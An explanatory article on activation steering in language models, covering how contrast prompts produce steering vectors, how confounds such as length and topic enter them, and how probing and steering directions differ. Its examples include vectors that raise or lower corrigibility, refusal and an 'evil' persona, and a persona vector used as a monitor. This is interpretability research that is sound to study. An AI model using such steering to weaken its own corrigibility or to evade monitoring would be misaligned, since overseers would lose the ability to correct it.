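# How the choice of contrast prompts determines which concept a steering intervention captures

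## How contrast prompts produce a steering vector

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes internally, without retraining the model or editing the user's prompt. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while it generates text. Depending on the vector, the model may flatter more, refuse more often, or talk more about weddings. To make most steering vectors, researchers run the model on two sets of contrast prompts, one that exhibits a concept and one that does not, and subtract the average internal state on the second set from the average on the first. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes the need for contrast prompts as an inherent limitation of existing steering methods.

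Two contrast prompts can differ in more than the intended concept. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses a multiple-choice question in which the speaker wants the model to use more slang and asks, "Do you consent to this change?" Option (A) is yes and option (B) is no. The positive prompt is the question followed by "(A)", and the negative prompt is the same question followed by "(B)". The intended concept is corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction from people. The prompts differ in corrigibility, but also in the letter, in yes versus no, and in whether the answer pleases or disappoints the speaker. A vector made from this pair alone captures every difference that registers in the model's internal state at the point where the researcher reads it. With several hundred pairs, some differences average out, and how the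 researcher wrote the pairs determines which ones remain.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in early steering work, an activation has 1,600 numbers, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 1,600 dimensions.

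In these models, an activation can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The activations in the slang example are therefore identical until the answer letter, so the researcher has to read them there. At that token, the activation mixes a fact about the text (this is an "A") with something the model has computed from the question (here "A" means agreeing). The mixture changes with depth. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by letter, but a separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers.

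### The formula

Write $h_\ell(x)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ when the model processes prompt $x$, read at the chosen token. If $P$ is the set of positive prompts and $N$ the set of negative prompts, the difference of means is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x).$$

Where the prompts come in matched pairs, subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same vector.

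Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two positive prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two negative prompts give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so the steering vector, which is their difference, is (3, 0). The second number varies between the negative prompts, but its average is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. The first number is consistently higher for the positive prompts, so that difference stays in the vector, whatever caused it.

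To steer, the researcher adds the vector back at the same layer during generation:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors at every token after the user's prompt. In Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, a strength of +1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and a strength of −1 lowered it to 0.45. Their sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer at both strengths, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 at +1 and 0.56 at −1, although the corresponding vector in the smaller 7B model did raise sycophancy in free-text answers. Larger strengths damaged the quality of the text, which limits how much a larger $\alpha$ can compensate for a weak vector.

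### The main recipes

A steering vector can be computed from as few as two short texts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, called this method Activation Addition and used pairs such as "Love" and "Hate". They padded the shorter text until both had the same number of tokens, subtracted the second text's activations from the first's, scaled the result and added it to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. With "weddings" as the positive text and a blank as the negative, they steered GPT-2-XL to the topic of weddings more than 90% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. A blank did not always work as the negative text, since "Love" minus a blank left a hostile completion hostile, while "Love" minus "Hate" made it affectionate. With only one pair, incidental differences between the texts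 do not average out, and Turner and colleagues reported trying different pairs to find ones that worked.

Contrastive Activation Addition, the method behind the slang example, replaces the single pair with hundreds. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 pairs (corrigibility) and 1,000 (hallucination and sycophancy). Most of the questions came from existing evaluation datasets, and GPT-4 wrote those for hallucination and refusal. The rationale is that both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so its content cancels and leaves the behaviour. Whatever the two prompts share does cancel, but a feature that accompanies the intended answer in pair after pair remains in the vector.

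Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also use contrast but compute the direction differently. For a concept such as truthfulness, their template asks the model to consider how much of the concept a given statement contains, and they take the activations at the last token before the answer. For a behaviour such as honesty, they run the same instructions under a prompt that calls for the behaviour and a reference prompt that does not. They then take differences between activations and compute the first principal component, the direction along which those differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 stimuli were usually enough. They call the design of the stimulus and task a critical step.

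The direction in which the differences between paired prompts vary most can differ from the direction of their average. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, built vectors in several ways from the same pairs. On corrigibility questions, the target answer had an average probability of about 86% with the difference of means, 79% with the weights of a trained classifier and 64% with the principal component of the differences. The last figure may understate how well the original principal component method works. Im and Li's formula always subtracts the negative from the positive. For behaviours, Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every other difference, so that a shift common to all pairs becomes variation that the principal component can capture.

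The method that many later papers copy comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which starts from a trait's name and description and automates the rest. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *PERSONA*. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it. The language model also writes a scoring rubric and forty questions likely to bring the trait out, half for building the vector and half for testing it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the researcher subtracts the average activation over one group of responses from the average over the other. Many versions also filter the responses. *Persona Matters* (2026), for example, keeps a response only if a judge model gives it at least 50 out of 100 for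 both the trait and coherence. Because the contrast includes the model's own responses, the vector can also capture habits that come with acting out the trait, such as shorter sentences or a theatrical tone.

Some methods fit a more flexible map instead of adding one vector. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats simple addition as a partial version of an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and then adds a constant. The affine map is meant to address the fact that addition shifts the activation by the same amount whether or not the behaviour is already present. Fitting the map still requires activations from chosen examples, so a poor choice of examples harms it too.

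### A pipeline from 2026

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the persona recipe at a larger scale. They wrote short definitions of 20 concepts, including "evil", "hedging" and "maritime" (using nautical language whatever the subject). For each concept, GPT-5 wrote 5 prompt pairs and 100 questions. Combining every pair with every question gives 500 differences per layer, and their average is the steering vector. The researchers then searched for a good layer and strength by scoring the output on another 100 questions written by GPT-5.

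Robertson and colleagues scaled all 500 differences in this grid to the same length and divided up the variation in their direction. Averaged over concepts, layers and three models, the question accounted for 42% of the variation, the prompt pair for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. The direction therefore varied more with what the model was talking about than with the choice among the five prompt pairs. The 16% probably underestimates how much wording can matter, because one model wrote all five pairs from one definition.

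### What the experimenter chooses

With any of these recipes, the researcher still has to choose the wording of the contrast, the topics, the negative side, the answer format, the token position and the source of the text.

Small changes in the wording of contrast prompts can change which concept the vector captures. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts one vector from an "I am X" framing, for a trait of the model, and another from a "You are X" framing, for a trait of the user. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoLexSteer* that the two sides of a contrast often differ by accident in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format or task framing. Their own prompts ask the model to guess a word from clues. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", they include "money" and "finance" on both sides, then add "teller" and "account" to the positive side and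 "bonds" and "reserve" to the negative side. They discard a pair of prompts if one list of clues is more than two tokens longer than the other, and about 130 of the 500 candidates for each pair of words pass this and their other checks. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) similarly uses 200 sentence pairs per personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure.

Topics often get less attention. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) combines each of 20 base prompts with 5 ways of inducing a persona, and the original persona method also builds each vector from 20 questions. Robertson and colleagues traced much of the variation to the question, so a different set of 20 could plausibly give a noticeably different vector.

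The negative prompts may express the opposite trait, express ordinary behaviour, or be blank. *BILLY* (2025) contrasts personas, such as an environmentalist, with a neutral instruction like "You are a helpful assistant." The resulting vector may capture role-playing in general as well as environmentalism. *Persona Non Grata* obtains low conscientiousness by reversing the vector for high conscientiousness, which is valid only if the model represents the two traits as opposite directions.

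The answer format affects which token positions a researcher reads activations from. For multiple-choice answers, the natural choice is the answer letter. For free text, the researcher can use the last token of the prompt, the first token of the response or an average over the whole response. *Persona Matters* computes a vector for each of these three and steers with the response average. Robertson and colleagues also found that the response average steered better, although the last prompt token better indicated which layers were worth trying.

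The text may come from a researcher, a language model, a psychological questionnaire or the behaviour of the model under study. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for risk-taking in nine ways. Vectors from descriptions of risk-loving people changed how models answered questionnaires but not how they gambled in a card game. Vectors from the models' own choices in the game did roughly the reverse. The directions that changed questionnaire answers were nearly at right angles to those that changed gambling.

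### Comparing directions, and reading as against steering

Researchers measure such angles with cosine similarity. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where the top line multiplies the vectors number by number and sums the products, and the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In a space of 1,600 dimensions two random directions typically land within a few hundredths of 0, so even a modest similarity can mean real overlap. Feng and colleagues found strongly negative values between opposite personality traits, as one would hope, but also a positive value between "nervous" and "careless". They suspect that descriptions of anxiety and of inattention often occur together in the training text.

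The same direction can be used to read a concept as well as to change behaviour. A probe measures how far an activation $h$ points along the direction $v$, usually with the product $v \cdot h$, without changing the model's computation. Panickssery and colleagues used their refusal vector this way and found that it aligned with phrases such as "I cannot help". Anthropic reports that its "evil" vector activates before the model begins an evil response, so it can be used as a monitor.

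Zou and colleagues point out that a direction that detects a concept won't necessarily steer the model toward it. A probe only needs a direction that correlates with the concept in the prompts used. If the corrigible answer were always "(A)", a probe that detected only the letter would classify every contrast pair correctly. Steering gives stronger evidence because it can show that the direction has a causal effect on the output. When Anthropic added the "evil" vector, for example, the model began to write about unethical acts. But a vector that combined malice with another trait, such as bluntness, could produce the same result.

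## What the average difference recovers in theory

How much malice and how much bluntness such a vector contains depends on the prompts used to compute it. A short derivation separates the concept from the other components of the averages and shows which of those components a researcher can reduce by writing more prompts.

### Three parts of a difference of means

Suppose that the activation for a prompt $x$ is a sum of separate contributions. All prompts share a starting point $b$. A prompt on the positive side adds $d(t)$, the shift that the intended concept causes when the prompt is about topic $t$. A prompt with some other feature $j$, such as being long or containing a list, adds $u_j$, whichever side it is on. Whatever else is peculiar to the prompt goes into a remainder $\varepsilon$, which averages out to zero over many prompts. Then

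$$h(x) = b + c(x)\,d(t_x) + \sum_j z_j(x)\,u_j + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 on the positive side and 0 on the negative side, and $z_j(x)$ is 1 if the prompt has feature $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over each side and subtracting removes $b$ and leaves

$$v = \underbrace{\bar d}_{\text{concept}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (p_j^+ - p_j^-)\,u_j}_{\text{confounds}} + \underbrace{\bar\varepsilon^+ - \bar\varepsilon^-}_{\text{noise}}.$$

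Here $\bar d$ is the concept's shift averaged over the topics of the positive prompts, and $p_j^+$ and $p_j^-$ are the shares of positive and negative prompts that have feature $j$. A feature therefore contributes to the vector in proportion to its imbalance, the difference between these two shares. It drops out if it is equally common in the positive and negative prompts, or if it does not affect the activations at that layer. Topics can be confounds too, for example if the positive prompts are about medicine more often than the negative ones.

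*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) offers a formal parallel for tasks whose answer is computed from three inputs. It splits the average activation into one term for each input and further terms for combinations of inputs. Under its design, the single-input terms average to zero when the difference between two of the inputs is held fixed, so they cannot affect a steering vector for that difference. Nothing guarantees this for ordinary contrast prompts, which can also have combination terms. For example, length might change how the model represents the concept, in which case $d$ depends on length as well as topic.

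Contrast prompts can be imbalanced even if nobody writes a biased one. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors that contrast questions a model answers correctly with questions it gets wrong, in a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the errors fall mostly on one of the two labels, the correct and incorrect groups also differ in label, and the vector approximates the difference between the average activations for the two labels. A researcher who hoped to strengthen the model's reasoning would instead push it toward one answer. Using equal numbers of each label in both groups would cancel the label difference.

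### A worked example

Take activations with two numbers. The concept raises the first number by 1 on every topic, and a long prompt has a second number 2 higher than a short one. Suppose that 90% of the positive prompts and 10% of the negative prompts are long, as could happen if a language model wrote the prompts and became wordier whenever it was asked for enthusiasm. The average second number is 1.8 on the positive side and 0.2 on the negative side. The difference of means is therefore (1, 1.6), and its cosine similarity with the concept's direction, (1, 0), is

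$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1.6^2}} \approx 0.53.$$

The vector's cosine with the length direction is 0.85, so it points more toward length than toward the concept it is named after. At a steering strength of 1, it moves the activation by the concept's full shift and by four-fifths of the shift from a short prompt to a long one. A larger strength multiplies both shifts by the same factor.

Other imbalances give the following vectors:

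| Long prompts, positive side | Long prompts, negative side | Difference of means | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 60% | 40% | (1, 0.4) | 0.93 |
| 75% | 25% | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| 90% | 10% | (1, 1.6) | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0% | (1, 2) | 0.45 |

The example so far has no noise, so none of these figures depends on the number of prompts. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that if the positive examples stay fixed and the researcher draws $N$ negative examples at random, the total variance of the difference of means is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the negative activations summed over all dimensions. Drawing the positive examples at random too adds a matching term for them. The typical length of the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving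 it takes four times as many prompts.

Adding more prompts can help very little. Suppose the example sits in an activation of 1,600 numbers, each with a random variance of 0.01, and there are 100 prompts on each side. The noise in the average difference then has an expected squared length of 1,600 × 0.01 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.32. If 90% of the prompts on one side and 10% on the other are long, the cosine between the average difference and the concept is about 0.51. Unlimited prompts with the same split would raise it only to 0.53, while balancing the lengths of the original 200 prompts would raise it to about 0.87.

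Chance also produces some imbalance. If half of all available prompts are long, two random samples of 50 will typically differ in their share of long prompts by about 10 percentage points, and two samples of 500 by about 3. Using more prompts shrinks this kind of imbalance, but doesn't reduce imbalance that comes from how someone wrote or selected the prompts.

### What pairing cancels

Matched pairs also cancel peculiarities of a question that would otherwise add noise, so pairing can make the estimate from a small prompt set much more precise. Pairing does not remove the confound term. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) lists topic, style, formatting and response length among the systematic differences that can remain.

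In the length example, suppose 100 positive and 100 negative prompts are paired so that 80 pairs match a long positive prompt with a short negative one, 10 pairs are long on both sides, and 10 are short on both sides. The shares of long prompts are still 90% and 10%, and the average difference is still (1, 1.6), because grouping the same prompts into pairs doesn't change their average. Pairing helps when a researcher uses it to hold a feature such as length fixed within each pair. She can do this only for features that she has thought of and can control, which excludes the length and tone of responses that the model writes itself.

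Im and Li proved that the difference of means is optimal in one precise sense. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two activations in a pair. For any distribution of pairs with finite means, the single vector $v$ that brings the negative activations closest to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance, is the average of $\delta$. The reason is that the average squared error splits into two terms:

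$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta - \bar\delta\|^2 + \|\bar\delta - v\|^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v = \bar\delta$. The calculation does not use the intended concept. For the pairs in the length example, the optimal vector is (1, 1.6), and the pure concept vector (1, 0) has a squared error 2.56 larger. Im and Li stress that the optimal vector depends on the dataset and need not be the best one for any individual prompt.

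### When the concept's effect depends on the topic

Even with no confounds and no noise, the vector can depend on the choice of prompts. The concept term $\bar d$ is an average over the prompts' topics, and a model may represent a concept such as caution differently when it discusses medicine than when it discusses law.

Suppose caution shifts activations by (1, 0) in medical prompts and by (0, 1) in legal ones. If 80% of the prompts are medical, the difference of means is (0.8, 0.2), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the medical direction and 0.24 with the legal direction. If 80% are legal, the two cosines swap. An even mix gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each direction and is shorter than either shift because the two shifts point in different directions. All three vectors are correct for the prompts that produced them. The appropriate one depends on the deployment distribution,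 the mix of prompts on which people will use the steered model. A researcher who knows that mix can in principle weight the topics to match it.

Robertson and colleagues measured how far this happens. For each concept, they used cosine similarity to compare the 500 activation differences from their grid of prompt pairs and questions, two at a time. Comparisons within a question show whether the five wordings agree, while comparisons between questions show whether the direction stays the same as the subject changes. Their measure, granularity, is the average similarity within questions divided by the average over all comparisons. It is close to 1 if the direction is stable, and high if the wordings agree on each question but the direction changes between questions. The overall average alone cannot distinguish this change from disagreement between wordings, because 99.2% of all comparisons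 are between different questions.

Concepts with higher granularity steered less well, even after a search over layers and strengths. The correlation between granularity and the best score found was moderate (−0.46), and it does not establish that the turning caused the poor scores. However, Robertson and colleagues also tried to improve the vectors by clustering inconsistent prompt pairs and by preventing unusually large differences from dominating the average. The gains came mainly in concepts with low granularity. This would be expected if part of the disagreement is a real dependence on topic, which better averaging can't remove.

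Agreement among the differences is an imperfect sign of a good steering vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and found that vectors steered more reliably when the differences used to compute them pointed in similar directions. But a confound that accompanies the concept in every pair also makes the differences agree more. If all positive prompts in the length example are long and all negative prompts are short, every difference is (1, 2), so the differences agree perfectly.

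### Adjusting for variation within each side

The difference of means ignores how much the activations vary within each side, and that variation contains some information about confounds. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$ contains the variances and covariances of the activations within each side, averaged over the two sides. Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of this matrix reduces its components along dimensions that vary a lot within a side. The result, called the Fisher discriminant, is the direction that best separates the two sides relative to the spread within them.

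An activation has thousands of dimensions, usually more than there are examples, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore studied a whole family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} v,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives back the difference of means, and a smaller one adjusts more strongly for the covariance.

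This adjustment helps in the length example. A few positive prompts are short and a few negative prompts are long, so length varies within each side, with a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36. If we add a random variance of 0.1 to both dimensions, the full adjustment divides the concept coordinate by 0.1 and the length coordinate by 0.46, which turns (1, 1.6) into (10, 3.48). This raises the cosine with the concept from 0.53 to 0.94. An intermediate adjustment, with $\lambda$ equal to the average variance per dimension, gives a cosine of 0.77.

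The whole improvement comes from the exceptions, the short positive prompts and the long negative ones. Without them, length varies only randomly within each side, and the adjustment leaves the direction at (1, 2). The adjustment can also make the direction worse. If some positive prompts express the concept strongly and others barely at all, the adjustment shrinks the direction's component along the concept's dimension. In the 90% and 10% case, an extra variance of 0.5 along that dimension lowers the cosine after adjustment to 0.43, which is worse than with no adjustment.

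The adjusted direction may also steer poorly for a reason unrelated to confounds. Suppose the concept raises the first number of a two-number activation by 1, and an unrelated disturbance adds the same random amount to both numbers. The difference of means is (1, 0). The best probe for reading the concept is close to (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the disturbance. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would also lower the second number, which the concept doesn't do. Sadeghi and Becker use a general version of this argument, taken from research on brain imaging, to explain why the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the best one for producing it.

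They tested the prediction with two concepts in three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. For sentiment, they used positive and negative Yelp reviews. A direction can look effective just because it disturbs the model more, so they measured how much each direction changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences and compared all directions at the same amount of disturbance.

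The best probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. But the difference of means was mostly better for steering. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. Across ten layers, three models and both concepts, steering worked best at or beyond the best probing region, toward the difference of means, in 59 of 60 combinations.

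For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference of means by 27% to 56% on new reviews, but this advantage depended on the texts used to build the directions. In the main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained 24 words and a closing phrase. When they built the directions from the steering prompts instead, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

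Im and Li (2025) also found that the difference of means worked better than a trained classifier's direction. Its lead ranged from 6 to 27 percentage points across the seven behaviours they tested, including corrigibility. They chose the best steering strength for each method separately and did not hold side effects equal, so the later comparison is stronger evidence.

Neither result means that the difference of means has fewer confounds. Both teams tested their vectors on held-out items from the datasets that supplied the directions, or from similar data. If true answers in TruthfulQA tend to have a particular style, a vector that promotes that style will also score well on the held-out questions. The length example shows that the adjusted direction can be closer to the concept while the raw difference is closer to what scores well on the dataset. Xenos and colleagues instead keep the directions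 in which the activations for one concept stand out from those for several others, which largely protected their vectors from a topic imbalance they had deliberately introduced.

### Different vectors with the same output

A researcher can calculate the difference of means exactly from a given set of activations. Inferring a steering vector from the model's output is harder, because many different vectors may have the same effect on what the model writes. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) proved a result of this kind in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*.

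Let $o(x)$ be the scores that the model assigns to all possible next tokens after prompt $x$. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the steered scores are approximately

$$o(x) + \alpha\, J(x)\, v,$$

where the matrix $J(x)$, the Jacobian, describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activation. Suppose that the later layers ignore some direction $n$, so that $J(x)\,n = 0$. Then $J(x)(v + n) = J(x)\,v$, and the vectors $v$ and $v + n$ produce the same scores. Any multiple of $n$ works as well, so there are infinitely many such vectors. No test of the model's outputs can establish that $v$ is the true direction of the concept.

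Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the later layers respond smoothly almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough for different levels of a trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that at least some changes to the activation affect the output. The argument also requires a direction in which changing the activation does not affect the output, and the assumptions do not guarantee that one exists. A model scores tens of thousands of tokens and an activation has only a few thousand numbers, so every direction might affect some score slightly. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, and two vectors are fully equivalent only if their difference has no effect on the output for any prompt. The approximation becomes less accurate as the steering strength increases.

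The experimental evidence for ignored directions is mixed. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ignored directions from how activations varied across 200 prompts. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, only 59 of 4,096 directions varied by more than their threshold. But a model may be very sensitive to a direction in which its activations vary little, and 200 prompts can produce at most 199 directions of variation around their mean, however many directions the later layers ignore.

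A more direct test was to add a second vector, at right angles to the steering vector and of the same length. If the later layers were insensitive to it, the token scores would hardly change. In Qwen2.5 3B, adding it changed the scores 85% to 105% as much as steering had, and in Llama 54% to 84% as much. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores more. Geometry accounts for much of that, since replacing a vector with one at right angles moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as adding the second vector does.

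The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that common measures of a trait often fail to distinguish between vectors. Classifiers rated the generated text for five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding random perpendicular vectors of unit length changed the average rating by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the usual threshold for a small effect. In another test, however, the gap reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Two sentiment vectors for Llama with a cosine of −0.54 led to similar ratings, but that could mean either that both worked equally well or that neither changed the rating much.

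Non-identifiability and confounding are separate problems. A direction that the later layers ignore doesn't affect the output, so a vector that contains one steers as well as a vector that doesn't. A confound matters because the later layers may respond to it. In the length example, if the later layers ignored the length direction, (1, 1.6) would steer exactly like (1, 0), and its cosine of 0.53 with (1, 0) would greatly understate how well it steers. If they respond to length, the steered model may write differently in ways a researcher can measure. Balancing the prompts removes the confound, but the vector still can't be identified from outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof allows for confounding between traits and prompts but does not depend on it.

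For this reason, two vectors that point in different directions may still have the same confounds. Braun compared vectors from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly well. This could be because the vectors differ in directions that the model ignores, or because they combine the same concept with different confounds.

### Whether a direction stands for one concept

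The examples so far have treated a direction as having the same meaning at every strength. This is part of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. In 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic described two components of the hypothesis: that a model represents a combination of features by adding their vectors, and that a longer vector represents a stronger presence of the same feature.

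Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both. In one experiment, he trained a steering vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths he applies. One of the tasks is writing text with negative sentiment. Making this vector longer changes the task instead of intensifying it. In the other experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer toward a different task, and their sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

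Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step until it produces the desired outputs. One could object that he searched for strange vectors and found some, while a difference of means comes from activations that the model computes in ordinary use. Hewitt replies that averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better. He asks anyone who thinks the distinction is important to define "natural" precisely. His experiments prove that the later layers can treat one direction in several unrelated ways. They do not show how often this happens with differences of means.

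There is evidence that weak steering behaves fairly regularly. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the effect of each direction in their family from its cosine with the difference of means and the strength at which it reached the permitted disturbance. In each of six combinations of model and concept, the predictions for 14 directions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were too low in several cases, including sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where components at right angles to the difference of means also steered. This regularity is compatible with Hewitt's result. Under the approximation in the non-identifiability proof, doubling a small strength doubles the change in the token scores. A vector that switches between four tasks must be strong enough for that approximation to fail.

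*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tested whether a vector that steers toward a concept contains the model's own feature for it. The paper used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, each active on only a few inputs. For 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, the concept's feature was among the 20 most prominent in the steering vector at most 0.4% of the time with any of four methods. This may be partly due to the autoencoder, which can split a concept over several features or miss it. Still, the result is a reason not to infer what a vector contains from the behaviour it produces.

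The three-part decomposition still describes the vector despite Hewitt's experiments, because it concerns the activations before the later layers process them. An imbalance between the two sides still enters the average, more prompts still reduce only the noise, and the concept term still depends on the mix of topics. But the steered output doesn't necessarily divide into the same parts. Adding (1, 1.6) at a low strength might make a model's answers express the concept and also grow longer, while adding it at a higher strength might produce something that neither component produces alone. Researchers therefore have to check a vector for unwanted effects at each strength they intend to use.

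## Treating a prompt set as a sample

Testing a steering vector at several strengths shows only how it behaves on the prompts tested. Any broader claim requires generalising from those prompts to others, and the contrast prompts used to produce the vector raise the same problem. Survey researchers and experimental psychologists have studied this kind of inference for decades, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

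### Population, frame and coverage

The target population is everything a claim is about. For a steering vector, it is usually the distribution of inputs the model receives in deployment. The sampling frame is the list or procedure the researcher draws from, such as a telephone directory for a survey or GPT-5's replies to a particular instruction for a prompt set. Coverage error occurs when the frame misses part of the population. A convenience sample is whatever is easiest to get. Most sets of contrast prompts are convenience samples, because researchers write the prompts themselves, ask a language model for them or reuse an existing dataset.

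Suppose a pharmacy wants its chat assistant to hedge less, and a researcher asks one language model for 100 customer questions that might draw a hedged answer. She will probably get 100 polite, complete, correctly spelled questions in English, such as "Is it safe to take ibuprofen every day?" Real customers also paste in a list of six medicines with no question, type half a sentence on a phone, write in Spanish, or complain about the assistant's previous answer. If the instruction never produces such messages, asking for 10,000 questions won't produce them either. A human author would leave different gaps, but writing more prompts wouldn't fill those either.

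Survey researchers have a simple formula for the resulting error, and it applies to vectors too. If the frame misses a share $w$ of the population, then

$$v_{\text{frame}} - v_{\text{target}} = w\,(v_{\text{covered}} - v_{\text{missed}}).$$

Suppose the sampling frame misses 40% of the pharmacy's messages, and hedging shifts activations by (1, 0) in the messages it covers and by (0, 1) in the rest. Prompts drawn from the frame give the vector (1, 0), while the average over all messages is (0.6, 0.4), and the cosine between the two is 0.83. Drawing more prompts from the same frame would not reduce this error. If hedging shifted activations identically in both groups, the gap in the frame would cause no error, but the researcher can only check this by testing some of the missing messages.

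Authors also tend to pick typical examples. Wells and Windschitl discuss this in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999). A researcher comparing rock with classical music might choose the Rolling Stones and Beethoven, but both may be closer to the ideal of their category than to its average. In *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), Lin lists a similar fault in psychological research on language models, where a study of moral reasoning might use only variants of the trolley problem. A language model asked to write "evil" requests may likewise supply poisoners and bank robbers and omit petty spite.

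### The fixed-effect fallacy

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Egon Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard (Brunswik Society, 2022). They scrutinised how a study sampled its participants but generalised freely beyond the objects and conditions used in the laboratory. Herbert Clark made this criticism precise for language research in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973).

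Suppose 20 people recognise ten nouns faster than ten verbs. The usual statistical test shows whether another 20 people would probably do the same with the same 20 words. It provides no evidence about other nouns and verbs, because it treats the words as fixed, as if they were the only ones in the language. Clark's remedy was to test the difference twice. One statistic, $F_1$, compares it with the variation between people, and the other, $F_2$, compares it with the variation between words. The two combine into

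$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2},$$

which is always smaller than either. With $F_1 = 20$ and $F_2 = 2$, it is only 1.8, so consistency across people cannot make up for inconsistency across words. In simulations for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests using only one of the two statistics could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that Clark's combined test was too strict when the words varied little.

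In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) replaced the two separate tests with a mixed model, which estimates the variation between participants and between stimuli together. Stimuli are a random factor in this sense if others could have served the researcher's purpose equally well, even if the researcher didn't choose them at random.

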